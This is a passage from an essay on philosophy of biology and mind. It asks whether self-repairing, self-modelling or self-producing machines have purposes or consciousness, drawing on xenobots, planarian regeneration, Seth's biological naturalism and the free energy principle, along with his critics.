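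A self-model has a different standard, accuracy. Once Chen and colleagues' model had adapted to the plastic stick on their robot arm, removing the stick would presumably have counted as a change too. A robot can use a self-model to detect that its body has changed, but not to judge whether the change is bad. That judgment requires a task, such as walking forward, and engineers choose the task.

Xenobots are the best counterexample. Uncarved xenobots form a round shape and regain it after a cut, but the engineers specified neither the shape nor a rule for producing it. They therefore set no standard for the repair to meet.

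Regaining its round shape after a wound does not show that a xenobot has a standard of its own, because a form can return without any standard. A flattened drop of water also becomes round again, and nobody thinks it was damaged. Closing the wound is a better candidate for a purpose. The xenobot's skin maintains a boundary and regulates its salts, so a hole could threaten the cells that make the skin. On the organisational account, closing the hole could have a function even if being round has none.

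### Does evolution set the standard for organisms?

Organisms may also get their standards from outside, because evolution shaped what they repair. Selected-effects theories of function support this reply. As Roloff explains in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a thing has its function because selection favoured its ancestors for certain effects. A heart's function is to pump because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce.

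Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, defends a broader version. He defines a trait's function as an activity that, in the past, caused some members of a population to last longer or reproduce more than others. When biologists say that the function of a zebra's stripes is to deter biting flies, Garson takes them to be explaining why zebras have stripes.

On this view, neither a zebra nor a robot sets the standard for its own parts, whether stripes or legs. Some robots might even have the same kind of functions as animals. Cully and colleagues' program filled its map with gaits that had beaten slower ones. Garson defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing, and gaits that compete for the same place on a map seem to fit that definition. A gait's function would then be to move fast, in the same sense that the function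 of stripes is to deter flies.

The two theories differ over traits whose effects have changed. If an organ no longer does what selection once favoured but now helps the animal in a new way, it has only the old function on a selected-effects theory and only the new one on the organisational account. Anthrobots are a real case of this kind, because evolution never selected them for repairing themselves. If closing a hole helps to maintain the whole anthrobot, it could have a function for that body on the organisational account, but not on a selected-effects theory.

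Mossio and colleagues object that one cannot learn what a part does now from its selected-effects function. Garson argues in *Against Organizational Functions* (2022) that organisational accounts give functions to things that should not have any. For example, they might give one to a printed gear that helps a 3D printer make a bracket, if the bracket also helps the printer make gears.

One could accept that result, in which case the gear would serve the printer's own upkeep as well as its owner's wishes. Nicholson notes that farm animals similarly do extra work for people while continuing to act for themselves. So a purpose that comes from a designer does not rule out one that comes from the machine's own organisation.

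Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) reply more directly to the appeal to evolution. They argue that natural selection explains only extrinsic purposiveness, the kind people once credited to a designer, and that selection can happen only if purposive organisms are already struggling to exist. They are right that selection among organisms requires organisms that can stay alive, but it is less clear that these must have purposes. Cully and colleagues' gaits also underwent selection without doing anything to keep themselves in existence, though engineers had set up that competition.

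### Flatworms that regrow a second head

Work from Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University suggests that survival does not determine which form an organism restores, which counts against the idea that survival sets the organism's standard. Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a fragment, normally with a head at one end and a tail at the other. In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues briefly treated fragments with a chemical that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. About a quarter of the fragments grew a head at each end, while most of the others looked normal.

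The researchers later cut up the normal-looking worms in plain water, and about the same proportion of the new fragments grew two heads. The first treatment had changed what the worms would regrow, although this did not show until they were cut. The difference was in the pattern of voltages across their cells, not in their genes, and the researchers could restore normal regrowth by changing that pattern.

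One-headed and two-headed worms can both live in a laboratory, so survival does not determine which form counts as restored. Experimenters also changed the target form from outside, much as an engineer might edit a blueprint. A defender of the argument can reply that the worm's own cells maintain the voltages, which would disappear if the cells died. This distinguishes them from a blueprint in a computer's memory, but it leaves a weaker claim about organisms, that survival limits the forms a worm can restore and something else selects one of them.

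Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe such target forms as goals of groups of cells. They define a goal as a state a system steers towards, whether or not it knows what its goals are. For example, flatworms placed in a barium solution quickly lose their heads and then grow new ones that can function in barium. The cells do this by changing the activity of only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands, although nothing in their history had prepared them for barium.

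Pezzulo and Levin also discuss newts with extra sets of chromosomes, an example that appears in Nicholson's paper too. These newts have larger cells, but their kidney ducts are the normal size because fewer cells form each one. According to Nicholson, it takes one to three cells instead of the usual three to five. He presents this as a difference between organisms and machines, since the size of a machine depends on the size of its parts. Pezzulo and Levin see it as flexible problem-solving that engineers could learn from.

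The newts show that a target can stay the same when the parts change, which supports both readings, but they don't show whose target it is. A thermostat also regulates a room towards a target temperature, and that target belongs to whoever set it.

### Are there purposes in nature at all?

The most radical objection comes from Maturana, a co-founder of the theory of autopoiesis, who held that living systems have no purposes and that observers add them when they describe such systems. Varela first agreed but later changed his mind, as *Life after Kant* shows. Villalobos and Ward (2014), in *Living Systems*, use Maturana's view to criticise enactivists, including the later Varela and Evan Thompson.

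Enactivists often contrast organisms, which determine their own behaviour, with machines, which people control from outside. Maturana rejects this contrast, arguing that every physical system behaves as its own structure determines. Pressing a button on a tape recorder starts the music, but the recorder's structure determines what happens next, just as a bacterium's structure determines how it responds to what acts on it.

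Villalobos and Ward also question whether a circular process can be directed at anything. A bacterium's movements affect what it senses, which in turn affects how it moves. They compare this loop to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, does not point anywhere. The loop itself gives no reason to treat sugar as its target, though an observer may see the bacterium as aiming at sugar.

The bacterium's response to sugar and not to other things is also not enough to show that it has a purpose. A candle flame depends on oxygen and not on argon, and it also keeps itself going, yet nobody thinks it seeks or values oxygen. Villalobos and Ward conclude only that enactivists have not derived purposes from circular organisation. They do not claim to have proved that organisms lack purposes.

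If Maturana is right, neither a flatworm nor a robot repairs itself for its own sake, and the argument from derived teleology fails. The two would still differ in what they produce. *Living beings as autopoietic bodies* (Villalobos, 2019) defines living things without mentioning purpose, as bodies that make their own components through chemical reactions. It discusses a system that regulates a person's insulin through a wireless link to a smartphone. This system extends the control of the person's body chemistry but not the chemical production itself. A robot's fault detector similarly controls a repair without making any parts.

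In the best enactive answer, purpose depends on more than a loop between sensing and moving. Weber and Varela base it on a living thing's need to keep producing itself. Di Paolo adds the condition of adaptivity, which a bacterium meets but a flame does not, because a flame cannot change its behavior when oxygen runs short.

Villalobos and Ward asked enactivists why circular organisation and selective response should produce purpose together if neither does so alone. The same question applies to self-production and adaptivity. An enactivist can reply that self-production gives a system something to lose, and adaptivity lets it act to avoid the loss. A robot that returns to its charger before its battery runs out has only adaptivity, because it loses nothing it has made if the battery goes flat.

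A follower of Maturana could still describe the bacterium's response as chemistry and leave purpose out. Weber and Varela, following Jonas, argue that people know from their own experience what it is to strive to go on living, and can recognise the same striving in other organisms. But people, unlike bacteria, have nervous systems, so they cannot tell from their own experience whether the striving comes from having one or from being alive.

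## Would a machine that models or produces itself have a mind?

Some people think that a machine could have a kind of mind because it models itself, and others that it could have one only if it produces itself. The two arguments need separate evidence, because a machine might do either without the other. The four-legged robot at Cornell had a model of its body but made none of its parts, while a tree makes its own wood and leaves, presumably without any model of its shape.

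Both are mainly about consciousness. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, a thing is conscious if there is something it is like to be that thing. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) gives the examples of a bat, which probably has experiences, and a stone, which probably has none.

### Is a self-model a form of self-awareness?

Lipson, who helped build the Cornell robot, has called self-modelling a primitive form of self-awareness. Bongard made a similar claim in The Engineer, saying that the robot starts with little awareness of its own body and builds up "a sense of itself" by interacting with the world.

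The robot can be called self-aware if the term means only that a system has information about itself and uses it, because the robot used its model of itself to plan gaits it had never tried. A phone that shows its battery level is also self-aware in this sense, though much less so. But the term usually also suggests that the system experiences being itself, and the experiments did not test for experience.

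The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has used the same robot to argue that a self-model can exist without experience. In his theory, people feel that they are selves because their brains model the whole person and they can't recognise the model as a model. The robot's model covered only the size and layout of its limbs, and a program used the model for planning.

People also have unconscious models of their bodies. The critique *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* quotes the philosopher Matthias Michel, who lists posture among the many things living bodies maintain unconsciously. A passenger standing on a bus constantly makes small corrections without noticing, and to make them the brain must keep track of the limbs. If a body model can work unconsciously in a person, having one is not enough to make a robot conscious.

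To support a stronger claim, Lipson and Bongard would have to find out what makes some of a person's body models conscious, then show that the robot has it too. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) gives some possible answers from research on people, including making information available throughout the mind and being able to judge one's own mental states (metacognition). The Cornell robot had a hint of metacognition, because its program measured how much its candidate models disagreed and used the result to choose its movements.

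Some theories of consciousness require a different kind of self-model. According to higher-order theories, which Seth reviews, a mental state is conscious if another mental state represents it in the right way. According to attention schema theory, consciousness arises from a system's model of how it controls its own attention. These theories might allow for a conscious machine, but they give little reason to think the Cornell robot was one, because it modeled its legs, not its attention or thoughts.

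The example of posture is probably enough to show that a self-model can exist without experience. But to show that this robot had no experience, Metzinger would need a correct theory of what experience requires, because the robot couldn't have reported an experience if it had one.

*From Maps to Metabolism* describes a more general objection from Alexander Lerchner. A robot's sensors turn physical forces into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into numbers, and the controller works only on the numbers. Adding a body therefore leaves the controller as cut off from the world as a program with no body. But nerves also turn pressure into electrical pulses before the brain can use it, so conversion alone can't rule out experience. The objection needs a further reason why an animal's signals are different, and a common answer is that the animal is alive.

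### Seth's argument from life

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. The opposing view, computational functionalism, holds that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware runs it. A program can move from one computer to another because its designers separated software from hardware. Seth argues that brains have no clean separation of this kind. For example, one study suggests that neurons sometimes fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the same pulse can both carry a signal and help maintain the cell.

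Autopoiesis makes this separation harder still. A computer can run another program after someone stops the first, but a cell that stops producing itself eventually falls apart. This is why Seth says that one cannot separate what an autopoietic system is from what it does.

Seth connects a cell's upkeep to experience through predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when they are wrong. On Seth's account, people experience the content of the brain's best guesses. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body, and they help to control it as well as describe it. Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they are closely tied to keeping the body alive.

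Seth then extends the account to all living things with the free energy principle, a mathematical theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An organism has to stay within a narrow range of states, so over time its sensory signals should not be too surprising. It cannot measure the surprise directly, but it can reduce a quantity called free energy, which is never smaller:

*F* = Σₓ *q*(*x*) ln[*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*, *s*)] ≥ −ln *p*(*s*)

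Here *s* is the signal and *x* is a possible cause of it. *q*(*x*) is the probability of that cause under the organism's current guess, and *p*(*x*, *s*) is the joint probability of the cause and the signal under its model. The right-hand side is the surprise, which is large when the signal is improbable.

Suppose an animal overheats 10% of the time. A heat signal occurs 90% of the time when the animal is overheated and 10% of the time when it is not. If the signal occurs and the animal still guesses a 10% chance that it is overheated, *F* is 2.08. If perception raises the guess to the correct 50%, *F* falls to 1.71, which equals the surprise and is the lowest value possible with that signal. To reduce *F* further, the animal has to act to change the signal. If it moves into the shade and the signal stops, *F* falls to 0.20 with a new correct guess.

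Seth suggests that the free energy an organism reduces by predicting well is, in some physical sense, the same as the free energy involved in metabolism. If so, experience and self-production are parts of one continuous process. Seth acknowledges that scientists still dispute both this equivalence and the broader claims of the free energy principle.

A critic might not be persuaded by this example, because a program that controls a fan could do the same arithmetic without a metabolism. Seth answers that simulating a process doesn't generally bring it about, just as nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts rain. That is a good reason not to assume that a program which predicts its temperature feels hot, but it doesn't show that the program would need a living body to feel hot.

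Xenobots have a small part in the argument. Seth mentions them and anthrobots because their cells do things that would not be expected from their usual roles or evolutionary history. Seth takes this as a hint that living material has abilities that computational accounts of the mind leave out, but says there is no direct connection to consciousness yet. The hint is weaker if Kriegman is right that sticky cells rearranging themselves can explain how a xenobot heals.

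If Seth's whole argument is right, a conscious machine would have to be "in some relevant sense alive". It would not have to contain carbon, and Seth does not claim that such machines are impossible. A robot that needed energy and an intact structure could have a real form of homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's conditions within safe limits. But Seth says this would not be autopoiesis, or self-production. The self-repairing robots with factory-made parts would not be autopoietic either.

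Being alive would not be enough either, so a xenobot might be alive without feeling anything. Seth compares life without consciousness to wind without a storm and leaves open what makes some living things conscious. One possibility he mentions is that a conscious organism combines many signals from its body and surroundings to survive.

### Why should self-production matter for experience?

In *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, the philosopher Leonard Dung reduces Seth's case to two claims, that there is some feature only living systems can have and that consciousness requires it. Dung argues that Seth gives no good reason to accept the second claim for any of the features he discusses, including autopoiesis.

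Other critics point out that these features also occur without consciousness. Fleming and the philosopher Nicholas Shea note that organisms in general are autopoietic. Michel adds that sponges, bacteria and yeast may be good at minimising free energy, and that people keep breathing under general anaesthesia, which removes consciousness while the body goes on producing itself.

These examples suggest that self-production is not sufficient for consciousness, as Seth accepts. It could still be necessary, just as a car needs fuel to run even though a parked car can have fuel too. But the examples remove one kind of support for Seth's view, because a change in self-production doesn't explain why a person loses consciousness under an anaesthetic and regains it afterwards.

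One thought experiment suggests that consciousness does not require self-production. In it, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon devices that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. By the end, no part of the brain produces itself, but the person behaves as before. If consciousness depends on self-production, the person's experience must have changed or faded. Yet the person would still describe the vivid colour of a red apple and notice nothing wrong. Functionalists find such an unnoticed change so implausible that they conclude the experience would survive.

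Seth doubts that anyone could make such devices. For example, some neurons communicate through nitric oxide, which spreads freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Seth also repeats the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. According to the critique of Seth's article, this objection is wrong because testing a theory against people's judgements about a case is a normal way to argue, and Block has changed his mind about it.

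Seth's doubts about the devices are reasonable, and they weaken the thought experiment as a guide to machines that people could build. But they concern how hard it is to copy a brain. If a silicon neuron failed because it could not detect nitric oxide, that would not show that a neuron has to make its own parts to contribute to experience.

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel separates two ways biology could matter. First, it could be necessary for some broad ability that consciousness requires. Someone who denies on this basis that computers can be conscious has to show that they could never do everything a frog does, for example. Schwitzgebel thinks computers may eventually match a frog. Second, biology could be necessary even if a machine had all of a frog's broad abilities. Two systems might then learn, plan and cooperate equally well, yet only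 one would feel anything. Schwitzgebel does not rule this out, but he thinks anyone who believes it has to explain what the extra ingredient does.

Research on machines might settle some of this. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Seth, Block and Giulio Tononi concluded that silicon-based AI is unlikely to become conscious however intelligent it gets. Fleming replies that their definition of intelligence is so broad that it covers any ability a researcher could measure, so no such ability could count as evidence of consciousness. Fleming and Shea consider it an empirical question whether abilities such as planning and imagination depend on biological details, and they see no reason to suspect that only consciousness does. In *Could AI become conscious?*, Mitchell (2026) agrees that current AI is not conscious but considers it a stretch to rule out conscious AI in principle.

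### Disagreements among biologically minded critics

Not all of Seth's critics are functionalists. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, calls Seth's article an indispensable counterweight to computational functionalism, but argues that many of the properties it lists are unique to living things only for now. Engineers already use the free energy principle in AI, build chips whose exact timing matters, and put AI into robots. They may also build self-maintenance into machines if it proves useful enough.

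According to Kleiner, this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. If they tie consciousness to properties like these, their theory may soon apply to machines. If they tie it instead to whatever machines cannot yet do, they will have to keep changing the theory as engineers catch up. The dilemma is serious for properties such as prediction and embodiment, but less pressing for full self-production, because building a robot that makes its own motors and processors from raw materials would be a much bigger change than giving a robot a better chip.

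Kleiner proposes to escape the dilemma by redefining biological naturalism as the view that no mathematical description captures the organisation that makes organisms conscious. Engineers need a description of what they build, so if this view were true, they could not make something conscious by giving it the right organisation. The new definition would protect the theory from future machines, but it could exclude Seth's own account. If consciousness turned out to consist in minimising free energy in a particular way, that account would not count as biological naturalism, because free energy is a mathematical quantity.

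In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) accepts a biological view of consciousness but doubts that animals act mainly to make their sensations predictable. A male funnel-web spider can live safely in its den for years, catching passing prey, but to reproduce it has to go out and face many surprises. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never sense whether the timing was right, so better timing can't make their future sensations more predictable.

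Seth had replied to an earlier version of this objection by arguing that an organism must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith answers that reproduction is not about keeping anything the same. The spider is a convincing counterexample to the claim that all behaviour serves to reduce surprise. The counterexample matters for machines because Seth relies on prediction to connect metabolism with experience. Without that connection, a biological naturalist needs another explanation of why a self-producing machine would be a better candidate for consciousness than one with bought parts.

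Godfrey-Smith himself gives self-production a less direct role. In IAI's *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he explores the idea that the make-up of nervous systems matters a great deal to feeling and less to intelligence. On this view, a machine that made all its own parts might still feel nothing if it lacked something like a nervous system.

Levin, whose laboratory helped to create the xenobots that Seth cites, draws almost the opposite lesson from such creations. His commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of living and engineered material and to unexpected abilities in very simple systems. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. This is a good reason not to dismiss a machine just because of its material, but it is not evidence that any particular machine is conscious.

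### Seth's reply about self-repairing robots

In *The Stuff Matters*, Seth answered the commentaries. Schwitzgebel's post *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (The Splintered Mind, 2026) quotes the part about his imaginary robot that orders its own spare parts. Seth objects that the robot depends on ready-made components. He grants that a robot that made its components from generic materials might really be autopoietic, but adds that it would be much more like a living thing than today's machines are.

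This is a good answer to the objection that an ordinary machine could easily be autopoietic. Schwitzgebel accepts that a system that made even its own chemical components might deserve to be called biological. He suggests treating being biological as a matter of degree, with "semi-biological" machines in the middle.

If being biological is a matter of degree, a theory that requires it for consciousness has to say how much is enough. The Splintered Mind notes that a moderate requirement might give intuitively right results for near-term AI, but that nobody has rigorously defended one. Seth's answer about the robot concerns whether a machine could produce itself. It doesn't explain why experience would depend on self-production, so it doesn't address Dung's second claim.

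### Could a vulnerable body give a machine feelings?

A robot may have something to lose even if it doesn't make its own parts. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose giving machines the goal of preserving themselves. They argue that in organisms with minds, feelings express the state of life in the body and help regulate behaviour. A machine that regulated its own condition might acquire something similar to feelings, which would give it a reason to care about what it does. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that such a robot would have to sense danger to its existence.

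Soft bodies suit this proposal because they are easy to damage and engineers can spread sensors throughout them. Man and Damasio give the example of the liquid-metal skin that detects and locates cuts. They predict that their machines would have equivalents of feelings and work better across a range of environments.

The 2019 paper is a proposal and reports no test on a robot. The Nebraska muscle has some of the right hardware because its soft body can detect and seal a puncture. But its builders were testing whether it could heal, and it followed a fixed series of steps. It did not learn to avoid knives or give up a task to protect itself.

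One could test the practical part of the proposal by building two robots with identical soft bodies and letting only one use signals about damage and energy to choose its actions. If that robot did better in unfamiliar places, using those signals would have proved useful. The experiment would not show that the robot felt anything, because a damage signal could do what pain does, interrupting a task and making the robot protect the damaged part, even if the robot felt nothing.

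On Seth's account, such a robot could have real homeostasis and still lack the self-production on which consciousness may depend. A commentary by Rosa Cao and colleagues proposes another requirement, that a conscious being must have internal states that evaluate how things are going and combine many considerations. The Splintered Mind replies that a sophisticated robot might meet this requirement too, and that it is unclear why consciousness would require valuing things instead of just registering them.

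### Necessary, sufficient or only evidence?

People who connect self-production with mind may be making one of three claims. Seth suggests that consciousness requires life, and with it something like autopoiesis, so self-production would be necessary for consciousness. Kirchhoff and Froese hold that every living thing has a basic kind of mind, so self-production would be sufficient for one if being alive consists in producing oneself. A more cautious claim is that self-production is only evidence of a mind, so a machine that had it would be a better candidate than one without it.

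These claims need different kinds of support. A single conscious being that did not produce itself would refute the claim that self-production is necessary, and a single self-producing thing without a mind would refute the claim that it is sufficient. Yeast is a plausible example of the second if "mind" means consciousness, but Kirchhoff and Froese could reply that yeast has the basic kind of mind they mean. Neither case would refute the claim that self-production is evidence of a mind, because evidence can be reliable without being right in every case.

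Seth also says that conscious AI becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* replies that this depends on the kind of likeness. A more energy-efficient computer is more like a brain, but that does not make it more likely to be conscious.

Self-production is evidence of consciousness only to the extent that it is more likely in a conscious machine than in an unconscious one. Suppose someone gives a robot a 2% chance of being conscious and then learns that it makes all its own parts. If a conscious robot is three times as likely to do this as an unconscious one, the odds rise from 2:98 to 6:98, a probability of about 6%. If both are equally likely to do it, the probability stays at 2%.

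Nobody has a reliable way to choose between those numbers. Seth points out that all known conscious systems are alive, and he takes this to show that biological naturalism is no more speculative than computational functionalism. But all the undisputed examples are animals, which also have nervous systems and a long evolutionary history. Researchers can't test which of these matters by stopping only an animal's self-production, because the animal would die.

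Engineers could build machines that have only some of the features that animals combine. One robot might behave like a frog but make none of its own parts, while another might make all its parts but have nothing like a nervous system. Comparing them would teach engineers something about consciousness only if they could tell whether either robot was conscious. According to Seth, reliable tests for consciousness exist only for people and perhaps some other animals.
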